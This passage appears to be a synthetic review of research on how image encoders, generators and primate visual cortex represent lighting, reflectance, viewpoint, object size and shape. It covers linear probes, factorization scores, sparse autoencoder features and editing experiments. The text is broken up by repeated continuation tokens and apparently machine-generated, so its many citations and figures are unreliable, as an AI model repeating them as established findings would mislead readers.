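| Same flat surface? | 94.5 | 96.3 | 92.3 | 91.4 | 81.3 |
| Does one support the other? | 92.8 | 92.1 | 90.6 | 90.8 | 84.1 |
| Two visible parts of one object? | 84.4 | 84.8 | 81.2 | 79.9 | 78.4 |
| Same material? | 83.5 | 83.6 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 65.5 |
| Perpendicular surfaces? | 82.1 | 86.0 | 71.8 | 71.3 | 62.0 |

Zhan and colleagues name material and occlusion (the question about parts of one object) as the models' weak points. But every model except Stable Diffusion scores lowest on the question about perpendicular surfaces, while Stable Diffusion scores lowest on material. Zhan and colleagues note that a low score could mean either that the model lacks the information or that a linear probe can't extract it.

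The results provide little evidence about reflectance, because "material" here means one of 46 categories such as wood, metal or fabric, so a black curtain and a white cushion get the same label. The shadow question tests lighting only indirectly. The classifier has to match an object with its own shadow instead of another object's, and since shadows usually touch the objects that cast them, it might succeed using only the positions of the two regions. A probe given only those positions would have been a more useful baseline than guessing. The test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, so the study did not test any of the questions under deliberately unfamiliar lighting.

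### Reading the light from a face

More recent work estimates the lighting itself. *Where Should the Lamp Go?* (Chen, 2026) describes LightMatch, a system that advises photographers where to put a lamp for a portrait. LightMatch represents the light around a face with nine numbers: one is the average over all directions, three form a vector pointing towards the main light, and five add finer detail. Rendered faces come with exact lighting labels, but the system has to work on photographs.

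Chen compared five frozen models by training a predictor of light direction on renders and testing it on real faces. DINOv3 had the lowest errors on both. On the real faces, its average errors were 15.6° for the light's horizontal direction and 13.0° for its height. Always guessing the same horizontal direction gave an average error of 35°. The predictor is a small attention network that reads many patches, so the result doesn't show that DINOv3 encodes lighting linearly.

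Linear probes on Qwen3.5-27B, a model that answers questions about images, transferred much worse from renders to real faces. Their horizontal error was 13° on renders at the best layers, but between 40° and 67° on real faces in the 12 layers tested, which is worse than guessing. Testing only on renders would therefore have suggested that the probes worked. These probes had fewer training images and used a single average over the whole picture, so Qwen's features may not fully explain the poor transfer.

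The full system takes one photograph with the lamp off and another with it on. Because light from different sources adds up, subtracting the first reading from the second should leave only the lamp's contribution. In rendered portraits with room lighting absent from training, the median error in the lamp's direction was 5.7°. On composites of real faces it was 8.2°, but 34.5° when the predictor was trained only on renders. In real photographs of one person, the subtraction worked well only when the lamp was at least about twice as strong as the room light. The median horizontal error was then 6° to 15°, depending on the conditions, compared with 37° to 68° for weaker lamps.

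Chen's tests include unfamiliar lighting, but the system predicts the lighting, not the reflectance of the skin. It may not need to predict reflectance to find the direction of a lamp. If one person's skin reflects half as much light as another's, both sides of the face are darker by the same factor, and the pattern of light and dark stays the same.

### Generators that paint a grey ball

Film crews photograph a grey ball on set to record the lighting, because its shading shows where the light comes from. In *Shedding Light*, Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026) had 16 image generators paint such a ball into photographs of real rooms. Each photograph originally showed a real ball, which the researchers covered with a flat grey disc before giving the picture to the generator. They then compared the light direction estimated from the painted ball with the direction from the real one.

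The median error was near 16° for a typical generator. FLUX.1 Fill did best, at 11.4°, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 did worst, at 34.8°. The estimate can be off by up to about 9°, so the best generators may be more accurate than their scores suggest. Newer and larger models were not consistently better. With the three worst models left out, the median error was about 12° for light from the front and 42° for light from above and behind, and the generators tended to render the light as more frontal than it was.

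A generator could get the ball's colour right by copying nearby colours, but the direction of the shading is harder to copy. The pictures also had room for a second ball, where the light came from a slightly different direction. For 12 of the 16 generators, the difference in light direction between the two painted balls was off from the real difference by a median of 5° or less. Most of the generators therefore seem to take the layout of the room into account.

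The benchmark measures output, not internal features. A well-shaded ball is evidence that the generator used information about the light, which a successful probe can't establish. But it doesn't show at which layer the information was available or whether it was separate from reflectance. A badly shaded ball could come from a generator that represents the light accurately but renders the ball poorly.

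Giroux and colleagues address reflectance only briefly. When they specified the ball's albedo in the prompt, its brightness hardly changed. They attribute this to the ambiguity between a pale surface and a strong light, although the models may have ignored that part of the prompt. They did not score light intensity because of the same ambiguity.

### When light ends up in the albedo

The clearest test of reflectance under new lighting comes from a network trained for that purpose. *VISAGE* (Krauß, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) predicts the albedo of a person's head from a few photographs and a 3D scan. The researchers rendered people who were not in the training set under 10 lighting environments that were also new to the network, and measured how much the predicted albedo changed between environments.

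The table gives average colour differences on a standard scale, where a difference of about 1 is just noticeable when two colours are side by side.

| Region | Change in the input colours | Change in predicted albedo | Error against true albedo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole head | 9.38 | 1.56 | 4.41 |
| Face | 11.06 | 1.53 | 3.35 |
| Eyes | 10.94 | 1.35 | 3.68 |
| Mouth | 11.34 | 1.43 | 3.16 |
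| Hair | 5.94 | 1.65 | 6.62 |

The network removes 83% of the variation that the lighting causes. The last column shows the errors, which matter because a network that predicted the same skin colour for everyone would be unaffected by lighting but often wrong. The errors are larger than the changes, especially for hair, and stay about the same across environments. Most of the remaining error therefore seems to have little to do with the lighting.

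Averages can hide individual failures. Krauß and colleagues report that the network sometimes includes strong cast shadows and coloured light in the albedo, most visibly in hair. A dark patch under a fringe could be shadow or darker hair, and the photographs may not show which it is.

Corbi and colleagues found similar errors in images of rooms. Their method and its competitors sometimes shift the colours of whole surfaces, and some of these methods turn windows or metal nearly black. The researchers attribute part of the problem to the rendered training scenes. The Hypersim collection gives an albedo near zero both to many dark objects and to materials that aren't matte, so training on it does little to teach a network to distinguish the two.

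When Corbi and colleagues gave their network an estimate of the shading as an extra input, the share of human judgements that its output contradicted fell from 24.4% to 18.4%. An estimate of surface orientation raised the share to 33.4%. The network had evidently been treating some of the shading as surface colour, and the orientation estimate did not correct this.

Corbi and colleagues trained on rendered interiors and tested partly on laboratory and household photographs, so the lighting, cameras, objects and materials were all new to the network, and the scores don't separate their effects. The MIT photographs show each object under 11 lamps, so they could be used to measure directly how much the predicted albedo changes with the light. The scores in the comparison don't measure this because they are averages over all the pictures.

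Neither network shows what a frozen model represents. Corbi and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion XL but retrained the part that makes the predictions, so its accuracy may come from the new training. None of these six studies fits a reflectance probe to a frozen encoder such as DINOv3 and tests it under lighting not used in the fitting. Ding's scenes included a moving lamp, but the probes predicted the camera's direction.

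Such a test would be fairly easy to run on rendered objects, with new lamps and a simple pixel baseline as in the earlier example of the four cards. Krauß and colleagues' comparison would also work here. If the pixel colours change by 9 units between lamps and the probe's output changes by 8, the probe is mostly tracking the lighting.

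## Discarding viewing conditions or storing them separately

A network that predicts albedo should ignore lighting, because albedo doesn't depend on it. A general-purpose encoder has more reason to keep information about viewing conditions. For example, a robot picking up a mug needs the mug's location and the direction of its handle as well as its identity. The encoder could keep this information without confusing it with identity by storing the two along different directions. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* (Lindsey and Issa, 2024) proposes one score for discarding a viewing condition and another for storing it separately, and applies both to monkey brains and many networks.

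### Two scores and four small codes

Both scores use variance, the average squared distance of a set of points from their mean. To score viewpoint, Lindsey and Issa change only the viewpoint of a scene, compute the variance of the resulting embeddings, and average this over scenes to get V(view). V(all) is the variance over all images. Then

invariance = 1 − V(view) / V(all).

The score is 1 if a new viewpoint leaves the embedding where it was.

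Factorization depends on the direction of the movement rather than its size. Lindsey and Issa average each scene's embeddings over the viewpoints, so that only differences due to other things, such as the object, remain. They then find the few directions that account for 90% of the variance between these averages. If V(overlap) is the part of the viewpoint variance that lies along those directions,

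factorization = 1 − V(overlap) / V(view).

Suppose a model represents each image with two numbers, and the images show a mug and a shoe, each from two viewpoints. In all four codes below, the mug's average is (−3, 0) and the shoe's is (3, 0), so the object axis is horizontal.

| Code | Mug, views 1 and 2 | Shoe, views 1 and 2 | Invariance | Factorization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invariant | (−3, 0), (−3, 0) | (3, 0), (3, 0) | 1 | undefined |
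| Factorized | (−3, −4), (−3, 4) | (3, −4), (3, 4) | 0.36 | 1 |
| Tilted | (−5.4, −3.2), (−0.6, 3.2) | (0.6, −3.2), (5.4, 3.2) | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Entangled | (−7, 0), (1, 0) | (−1, 0), (7, 0) | 0.36 | 0 |

In the factorized code, every view is 4 units from its object's average, so V(view) is 16. Differences between the objects add 9, so V(all) is 25 and invariance is 1 − 16/25 = 0.36. None of the viewpoint variance is horizontal, so factorization is 1. A probe can identify the object from the first number and the viewpoint from the second.

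In the entangled code, the points move just as far, so its invariance is the same, but they move only along the object axis. One view of the mug is at 1 and one view of the shoe is at −1, so no cut-off separates mugs from shoes.

In the tilted code, each view is shifted by 2.4 units horizontally and 3.2 vertically. The horizontal part accounts for 5.76 of the 16 units of variance, so the factorization is 1 − 5.76/16 = 0.64. A straight line can still separate the mugs from the shoes, but a classifier may not find it from a few examples. If the classifier is trained without the mug's second view and places its boundary midway between the closest mug and shoe in its training examples, the boundary falls at −2.4 on the horizontal axis. The missing mug, at −0.6, is then classified as a shoe. In the factorized code, the boundary falls at 0 and the missing mug is classified correctly.

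Lindsey and Issa found a similar effect in a simulation with noisy data. When two variables shared more of their direction, classifiers trained on only a few examples became less accurate, even though the variables remained linearly separable.

Factorization also tends to rise with the number of dimensions, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other. A high score therefore needs a baseline for comparison. Lindsey and Issa used shuffled object labels for the monkey recordings and an untrained ResNet-50 for the networks.

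### Scoring the networks

For the networks, Lindsey and Issa started with 100 base scenes, each with an object on a natural background. They made ten variants of each scene for each of four parameters, changing only that parameter, which gave 4,000 images. They varied the background by replacing it, and the pose by rotating the object by up to 90° either way around three axes, moving it, and changing its size by a factor of up to 1.6.

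The other two parameters only partly reproduce real changes in viewpoint and lighting. "Viewpoint" meant cropping the picture to between 20% and 100% of its size, which never shows another side of the object. "Lighting" meant changing the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the whole picture, so shadows stayed in place. A network could cancel a uniform change in brightness by comparing neighbouring pixels, as with the two cards under one lamp. Some of the self-supervised networks in the study had also trained on the same kinds of crops and colour changes.

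In the networks' final layers, training raised factorization above the untrained baseline for all four parameters. It typically raised invariance to background and lighting but lowered invariance to pose and viewpoint. Networks can therefore become more sensitive to some scene properties as they learn to recognise objects.

The drop in invariance is hard to interpret, however, because the score depends on each factor's share of the total variance. Suppose the background contributes 60 units of variance, the viewpoint 20 and everything else 20, so that invariance to viewpoint is 0.8. If training cuts the background's contribution to 10 and changes nothing else, the total falls to 50 and invariance to viewpoint falls to 0.6, even though the viewpoint still moves the embedding as far as before. Some of the drop for pose and viewpoint could therefore be a side effect of the networks becoming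 less sensitive to background and lighting.

Lindsey and Issa then compared the networks with 12 datasets, six from macaque monkeys and six from humans. The datasets covered responses in brain area V4 (a middle stage of visual processing), the monkey inferior temporal cortex (IT, a late stage) and its human counterpart, as well as the mistakes that monkeys and people make when recognising objects. For the brain data, the researchers used a linear rule to predict the responses from each network's activations.

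For all four parameters, networks with higher factorization tended to match the brain and behavioural data better. Networks with higher invariance to background and lighting also tended to match better, but those with higher invariance to pose and viewpoint did not. The pattern held when all the networks had the ResNet-50 architecture. For pose and viewpoint, it also held when Lindsey and Issa computed the scores from ordinary films in which the objects or the camera moved.

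A correlation across networks can't show that factorization makes a network more brain-like, because something else, such as more varied training images, might improve both. Lindsey and Issa found that factorization improved predictions of how well a network matches the brain even after they took object classification accuracy into account. Accuracy therefore doesn't fully explain the correlation, but other common causes might. They describe their analysis as primarily correlative and suggest training networks directly for factorization to see whether the match improves.

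The correlation is also indirect evidence about brains. If networks that factorize lighting predict IT better, IT may factorize lighting too, but no one varied the lighting separately while recording from the monkeys.

### Rotating the monkey data

A more direct test used recordings in which the object varied independently of its pose and background. The recordings came from 128 sites in V4 and 128 in IT while monkeys looked at images of 64 objects. Both areas separated object identity from pose and background better than the shuffled baseline, and both factorization and invariance were higher in IT than in V4.

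Lindsey and Issa then altered the recorded data. They averaged the responses to each object and rotated the 64 averages together, so that the differences between objects lay along the directions in which responses to a single object varied most. Each response kept its offset from its own object's average. In the small example, the same rotation would turn the factorized code into the entangled one, lowering factorization from 1 to 0 and leaving invariance at 0.36.

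After the rotation, decoders were much less accurate at identifying the object from either area. This is better evidence that factorization matters than the comparison across networks, because the rotation leaves the amount of variation within and between objects unchanged. However, the result is about linear decoders, and decoding alone can't establish what information the monkey's brain uses.

### Position, size and pose in late stages

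Hong and colleagues found in 2016 that an object's size, position and pose are easier to decode from monkey IT than from earlier visual areas, according to the summary in *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020). This challenged neuroscientists' earlier expectation that late visual areas would lose information about an object's position and size as they became better at recognising it.

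The earlier areas contain this information in a less usable form. Reading an object's position against a cluttered background requires knowing which parts of the image belong to the object, and that is hard to compute with a weighted sum of early responses. *The spatiotemporal neural dynamics of object location representations in the human brain* reports that in people, too, information about an object's location on a cluttered background peaks in a late area that responds to objects. This information emerges similarly in networks trained to name objects, not to locate them.

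In *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) asked what happens to this information when monkeys learn new objects. Three macaques learned to distinguish eight objects, including an elephant and a chair, in 800 images with random positions, sizes, rotations and backgrounds, and were rewarded only for choosing the right object. The researchers then compared the trained monkeys' IT responses to new images with those of three macaques without this training.

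Learning to recognise objects does not appear to have made IT discard everything else, because position and size became easier to decode. Decoders for the trained monkeys were about 20% more accurate for position, 34% for distance from the centre of gaze and 50% for size. Accuracy for the object's rotation did not change significantly around any of the three axes.

The result for rotation is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the change around one axis ran from −0.07 to 0.14, which includes a gain as large as the one for vertical position (0.10). The study also compared different monkeys instead of recording from the same ones before and after training, although the main improvements in object decoding were larger than differences between individuals would explain.

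Sörensen and colleagues fine-tuned 660 versions of 11 existing networks on the monkeys' training images. Of these, 208 recognised the objects about as well as the monkeys, and 59 of those also reproduced the changes in object information in IT. Those 59 best predicted the gains for position and size, although nobody had trained them to report either. Both they and the less IT-like networks reproduced the lack of change for rotation.

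Late areas also keep information about much simpler patterns. Karami, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks*, scanned the brains of two macaques looking at stripes that leaned one way or the other. Using scans of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage, a decoder identified the direction correctly 66% of the time for both animals. Using scans of the front part of IT, it was correct 60% of the time for one animal and 59% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

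Orientation could be decoded at every intermediate stage except in one area of one monkey, although the title suggests that it disappears and then returns. Its layout on the cortex did change, then partly changed back. In one monkey, the places that responded differently to the two directions formed 32 clusters in the early areas, 13 larger ones in the middle areas and 18 smaller ones in IT.

Karami and colleagues also tested several image classifiers, but measured orientation only in the last layer before classification. Units that responded to faces, bodies and other objects alike distinguished the two directions better than units that responded to only one category, with average differences of 0.18 and 0.14. This resembles the pattern in monkey IT, but it doesn't show that orientation fades and re-emerges from one layer to the next.

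The tilt of a striped pattern is also simpler than the pose of an object, because a system can detect tilt without identifying any object. The study therefore shows that late stages retain simple image information, but not that they store it separately from information about the object.

### Real-world size

An object's size in a photograph depends on its real size divided by its distance. A toy car 10 centimetres long at a distance of 1 metre fills as much of the picture as a real car 4 metres long at 40 metres. In *Human EEG and artificial neural networks reveal disentangled representations and processing timelines* (2025), Lu and Golomb set out to tell apart the effects of real-world size, retinal size (the object's size in the picture) and depth.

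Lu and Golomb used 200 photographs, each of a different kind of object. They analyzed the networks with representational similarity analysis instead of fitting a probe. For each of the 19,900 pairs of photographs, they calculated how much a network's embeddings differed and how much the objects differed in real-world size. A positive correlation between the two sets of differences means that the network tends to place objects of similar size close together. Because the three properties are related, Lu and Golomb used partial correlations, which remove what the other two properties can explain.

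They applied the same method to EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity at the scalp, from ten people who saw the photographs. The match with depth peaked about 87 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, the match with retinal size at 138 milliseconds, and the match with real-world size at 206 milliseconds.

The networks showed a roughly similar order. In ResNet and an early version of CLIP, the first layers matched retinal size and depth, while the late layers matched real-world size most strongly. ResNet's late layer also matched retinal size, and CLIP's matched depth, but more weakly. When Lu and Golomb removed the backgrounds, the late layers still matched real-world size, though less strongly, and the match with depth almost disappeared.

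The measure of real-world size has a serious problem because size never varies within a kind of object. The sizes come from people's ratings of kinds, such as ferries, and each kind appears in only one photograph. A network that grouped ferries and subway trains together as vehicles would seem to represent size even if it had no information about how big anything was.

Lu and Golomb gave the objects' names to Word2Vec, a language model that represents words as vectors and is trained only on text. Its vectors correlated with real-world size (partial correlation 0.19) but not with retinal size or depth, and Lu and Golomb conclude that real-world size is partly a matter of meaning. In the EEG data, they also found an effect of size beyond what Word2Vec could explain. They report no such check for the networks, so the late layers may be encoding what the object is, and its size only by association.

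Lu and Golomb's depth measure, the size rating divided by the retinal size, is only a proxy, as they acknowledge. The rating scale is roughly logarithmic, with average ratings of about 100 for a grain of sand and 423 for a subway train. If the two filled the same number of pixels, the formula would put the train only about four times as far away as the grain of sand, when it would actually be thousands of times farther. The match with this measure nearly vanished without backgrounds, so it may partly reflect the type of scene, because photographs of large objects often show large spaces. This makes the claim that the brain processes depth before size much less secure.

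A better design would vary size within categories. Zeman and colleagues did something similar for shape in one of their image sets, whose 54 pictures combined six categories, such as animals and tools, with nine types of shape, so that an object's shape did not reveal its category. In four image classifiers, information about shape was generally present from the first layer, while information about category appeared only in the last few. The final layer contained both, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.36 for shape and 0.24 to 0.37 for category. An equivalent test for size would use photographs of toy cars, real cars, and other objects matching each in size, all at several distances.

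### Evidence from recent encoders

Most of the networks in these studies are older image classifiers or self-supervised versions of them. Nobody appears to have calculated Lindsey and Issa's scores for DINOv2, DINOv3 or SigLIP, or repeated the size and orientation studies on them.

The closest result uses a different measure. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*) studied what an encoder needs for linear classifiers to recognise familiar features in new combinations. They prove that, for features with two possible values, perfect success requires the embedding to be a sum of separate contributions, one per feature, and the directions in which different features change it to be at right angles.

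The proof assumes a standard training method and requires the classifier to give the same answers whichever suitable set of combinations it learned from. The tilted code does not meet this requirement. The classifier trained without the mug's second view got that view wrong, but the same method would have classified the shoe's second view correctly if that had been the one missing.

Uselis and colleagues found that embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models partly fit such a sum, and that the directions for different features were nearly perpendicular. Models whose embeddings fit the sum better also tended to do better on new combinations of features. This is again a correlation across models, but here the theorem gives a reason to expect it.

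If an embedding is a sum of separate object and viewpoint contributions, a change of viewpoint must move it in the same way for every object. This is stricter than requiring a high factorization score. A model can score high on Lindsey and Issa's measure even if viewpoint affects the mug and the shoe differently, as long as neither change is along the directions that distinguish them. Such a model could lack the shared plane for viewing direction that Ding looked for.

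*Mining Attribute Subspaces for Efficient Fine-tuning of 3D Foundation Models* (2026) links geometry, texture, camera motion and lighting each to its own subspace, or set of directions, in models for 3D tasks. It finds that all six pairs of subspaces are approximately at right angles. But two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions are typically within about 2° of a right angle, so the result is informative only if the subspaces overlap less than random subspaces of the same size.

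## Individual features and the effects of editing them

A factorization score describes a whole embedding. It doesn't show how a network produces a response that changes little when the view changes, or which parts of the embedding encode the lighting or camera position. Researchers study these questions by examining single units (individual numbers in a layer's output) or single directions in the activations, and by editing them to see how the network's output changes.

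### Left-facing and right-facing dogs

A well-known early example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues traced its units and the weights that connect them, and described how the network detects a dog's head by combining eyes, snout, fur and tongue. According to a forum summary of the article, titled *Zoom In an Introduction to Circuits*, the network detects left-facing and right-facing dogs separately, then takes the union of the two.

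A union of this kind takes little more than addition. Suppose L and R are the activations of the left-facing and right-facing detectors, and a unit in the next layer computes

dog head = max(0, L + R − 2).

A left-facing head, with L = 8 and R = 0, gives the new unit an activation of 6, and so does its mirror image. A car that weakly activates one detector, with L = 1, gives an activation of 0. The new unit responds equally to both directions, although each of its inputs depends strongly on direction. A probe could not recover the direction from this unit alone, but it could still do so from L and R one layer earlier.

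This design explains tolerance only for views that have a detector. A head photographed from directly above might activate neither input, and the unit would output 0. So the dog-head units don't show that the network has learned what stays the same when a head turns, which would let it recognise a head from a new angle. Photographs of dogs at many angles can't show this either if the training images included the same angles. A better test would train a network on one breed in left profile only, without the mirrored copies that researchers often add to training images, and then test it on the breed's right profile.

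### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Single units often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more features than they have units, using directions that overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover those directions. It rewrites each activation vector **x** as a sum

**x** ≈ **b** + z₁**d**₁ + z₂**d**₂ + …,

where **b** is a constant and the directions **d** are the same for every image. The autoencoder calculates the coefficients z from **x**. They are never negative, and most of them are zero. Each direction together with its coefficient is called a feature. In the basic version, training minimises

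squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the coefficients,

where the number λ sets how strongly the autoencoder favours small sums. Other versions fix how many features may be active.

Suppose the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) equals 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with coefficients that add up to 7. It also equals 5 times the third direction, and because 5 is less than 7, training pushes the autoencoder toward this second description.

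An autoencoder's preference for few active features can work against separating objects from lighting. For example, the first number in a vector might represent dark paint and the second a shadow. If the two usually occur together in the same proportions, a single feature for "dark and shaded" incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than one feature for each. Nothing in the training rewards the autoencoder for separating paint from shadow.

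In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025), Stevens, Chao and colleagues trained autoencoders with 24,576 features on the patch activations of CLIP and DINOv2. They labelled features by looking at the image patches that activated them most strongly. One CLIP feature responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag, so they called it a "Brazil" feature.

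They then looked for a counterpart in DINOv2 and found a feature that also responded to their pictures of Brazil. But in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the pictures that activated it most strongly were of lamps, so testing it only on pictures of Brazil would have led to the wrong label.

### What the strongest photographs leave out

A unit's label can also omit its dependence on viewpoint. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes a unit whose activity correlates most with a cat detector, although it appears to detect left-oriented whiskers.

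Looking at more of the photographs that activate a feature most strongly may not show whether the feature depends on viewpoint. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 photographs of mugs from the side and 10 from above. One feature has an activation of 10 for every mug, and another has an activation of 10 for mugs seen from the side and 0 for mugs seen from above. The ten strongest photographs for the second feature all show mugs from the side. For the first feature, all 1,010 photographs tie, and ten picked at random will all be side views about 90% of the time, so a researcher would probably label both features "mug".

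Photographs of mugs with low activations would distinguish the two features, but they never appear among the strongest activations. Similarly, if nearly every mug in the collection is lit from above, a feature that depends on this light looks the same as one that doesn't.

Rendered images avoid the problem because they can include rare combinations as often as common ones. These are the activations to expect from three kinds of feature:

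| The feature responds to | Mug from the side | Mug from above | Bowl from the side | Bowl from above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mugs from any view | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mugs seen from the side | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anything seen from the side | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A proper test would use many mugs and bowls and vary the lamp in the same way. Ding's renders, which vary one factor at a time, could serve as a model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) reports that Klotz and colleagues have evaluated features with both controlled changes to images and human annotations.

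### Automatic labels

Labelling tens of thousands of features by hand is slow. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted an automatic method from language models. They divided each image into 16 squares, and a captioning model described the textures, shapes and colours in each. A language model then received the captions from five images that strongly activated a feature, along with the feature's activation in each square, and proposed a concept to explain the activations.

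To score the proposed concept, the language model used it to predict the feature's activations in ten other images, five that strongly activated the feature and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, encoder and image collection, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. In one combination, shuffling the captions lowered the score from 0.35 to about zero, so the captions carry information about the features.

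These scores suggest that many features don't have a label that predicts their activity well. But Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that the captions lose visual detail, so a low score may reflect a poor caption rather than a confusing feature. This seems especially likely for lighting, because the captioning model was asked only about texture, shape and colour. A feature that responds consistently to light from the left could still score badly.

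The evidence that the score matches human judgement is limited. In a survey with 16 participants, the language model's scores and the participants' scores correlated at 0.62 across 14 images (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The images covered only two features, one for branches and one for water. Across the 27 combinations, the automatic score didn't correlate with another common measure of interpretability, the similarity of the images that activate a feature.

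### Features for depth and light

Some features seem to concern viewing conditions. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) reports that depth estimation from DINOv2's features relies on three families of monocular cues, which are signs of distance in a single picture, such as converging lines or shading. It also finds features for the illumination and motion blur of the whole scene, which are active on particular tokens such as the registers. Registers are extra vectors that a vision transformer processes alongside its patches and that don't correspond to any part of the picture.

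If a model stores information about illumination in its registers, it partly separates light from objects by location instead of by direction. A probe that averages only the patches on an object could miss this information. But an illumination feature in the registers doesn't show that the features on the object's patches are unaffected by the light, since the model could store the same information in both places.

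*Into the Rabbit Hull* also questions whether single directions are the right way to describe concepts. Each attention head in a transformer passes information between patches by outputting a weighted average of vectors, and the model adds the outputs of several heads. A patch's representation could therefore be a mixture of a few landmarks, such as a rabbit among animals and brown among colours, and a concept would be a region around a landmark. Moving the representation far enough along one direction could take it outside that region.

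### Local and global features in CLIP

A feature labelled "dog" might combine evidence from the whole animal or respond only to a patch of fur. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, devised a test to distinguish the two. They enlarged each picture to be one patch wider and taller than CLIP's input, then cut out two overlapping crops, one from the top left and one from the bottom right. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels but slightly different positions and surroundings.

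If a feature depends only on what a patch shows, it should be active on the same patches in both crops. Ro and colleagues measured how far each feature's activity moved, relative to the diagonal of the shared area, and averaged this distance over the five images that activated the feature most. In the smallest of three CLIP models, activity moved little for 17,329 features, which the researchers call local, and more for 7,247 features, which they call global.

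Next they removed one group at a time from the embeddings and fitted new linear probes. These are the results for the smallest model:

| Features removed | Accuracy at naming the object (%) | Overlap with true outlines (%) | Depth error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.8 | 25.9 | 0.884 |
| Local | 64.9 | 11.7 | 0.948 |
| Global | 75.5 | 26.0 | 0.862 |

Removing the local features did much more damage, especially to the outlines. However, the groups differ in size, and removing 17,329 random features might also have done considerable damage. The depth probe also received a summary vector for the whole image with every patch, so it could still use global information after the removal. In the model with the largest input images, removing the local features raised classification accuracy from 80.7% to 82.9%.

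The crops shift the frame by a single patch but don't change the viewpoint or the light, so a local feature could still depend on them. For example, a feature for the highlight on a glazed mug would stay on the same patches in both crops and count as local, although the highlight moves across the mug when the lamp or the camera moves. The test does identify features whose activity depends on more than the surface in a patch, and researchers shouldn't interpret those features as properties of that surface.

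### Would another autoencoder find the same features?

An autoencoder starts training from random values. If a different start gives different features, a "mug" feature may reflect one training run more than the encoder. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, treat such features only as candidates, noting that they may be unstable across runs, split into several related features, or mix things together.

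Li measured the instability by its effect on the encoder. For each of three settings, Li trained five autoencoders that differed only in their random start, then paired features one-to-one between autoencoders by how similar their directions were. Li deleted a feature from the encoder's activations, separately deleted its partner, and compared how the two deletions changed the encoder's final output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from the first deletion.

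In a middle layer of DINOv2, 12% of pairs passed, compared with 41% in a late layer of SigLIP and 70% in a late layer of DINOv2 with half as many features. When Li shuffled the partners, no pair passed. The shares of features that passed with their partners in all four other autoencoders were lower, at 8%, 33% and 57% respectively.

Two features with similar directions can still fail as a pair because they can be active on different parts of an image. Most of the failures don't come from one autoencoder splitting a feature that another keeps whole. When Li replaced each feature's partner with the best weighted sum of all the features in the other autoencoder, the share that passed in the most stable setting rose only from 70% to 72%.

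Li's autoencoders were trained on just 4,000 photographs, and larger training sets might give more stable features. The settings also differed in several ways, so the results don't show whether the layer or the number of features matters more. Still, the low figure for the middle layer is a good reason to repeat any finding about a single feature with a second autoencoder.

A feature that recurs across autoencoders can still have the wrong label. Two autoencoders trained on the same photographs might both learn a feature for mugs seen from the side, which would pass Li's test even if it were labelled simply "mug". Li had also planned to check whether features keep the same labels across autoencoders, but the available object annotations provided labels for too few features.

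### Removing the viewing direction

Image generators are well suited to editing experiments because the result is a picture. In PixArt-α, Ding edited the plane for viewing direction, which is spanned by the two directions that all the sphere scenes share.

Ding edited only the patches inside a small square at the centre of each sphere. To remove the plane, Ding set each patch's two coordinates in that plane to their average over the training scenes and left the rest of the vector unchanged. Decoders fitted on unedited activations then estimated the viewing direction at later blocks. As controls, Ding removed a random plane, and also six other directions that together carried as much variance as the original plane.

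The table gives the average error in degrees. The last column shows how much each edit changed the model's output, which is a prediction of the noise in the image.

| Edit at block 6 | Error at block 7 | Block 12 | Final block | Change in output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.7 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 0 |
| Remove the viewing-direction plane | 36.6 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 3.8 |
| Remove six other directions | 8.8 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
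| Remove a random plane | 7.0 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 0.7 |
| Turn the plane by 180° | 95.2 | 46.7 | 28.8 | 2.6 |
| Turn a random plane by 180° | 27.1 | 14.7 | 11.0 | 1.7 |

Removing the six other directions disturbed the output almost four times as much as removing the plane, but it barely affected the decoded viewing direction. The higher error at the next block after the plane is removed therefore comes from losing the information in the plane, not from general damage. This partly answers the objection that decoding information from a model can't show that the model uses it, because later blocks evidently take information about viewing direction from the plane.

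By block 12 the error had fallen back to 15°, so the plane isn't the later blocks' only source for the direction. They probably recovered it from patches that Ding hadn't edited, such as those on the floor and the shadows, though some information about it may have survived outside the plane in the edited patches.

Writing a new direction into the plane was less successful than removing the old one. After Ding turned the plane's coordinates by 180°, the directions decoded at the next block were about 90° from both the original and the new direction. At later blocks, the decoded directions moved back towards the original. Turning a random plane's coordinates with an edit of the same size also raised the error, to 27°, so some of the disruption comes from the size of the edit.

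### Why the generated view stays put

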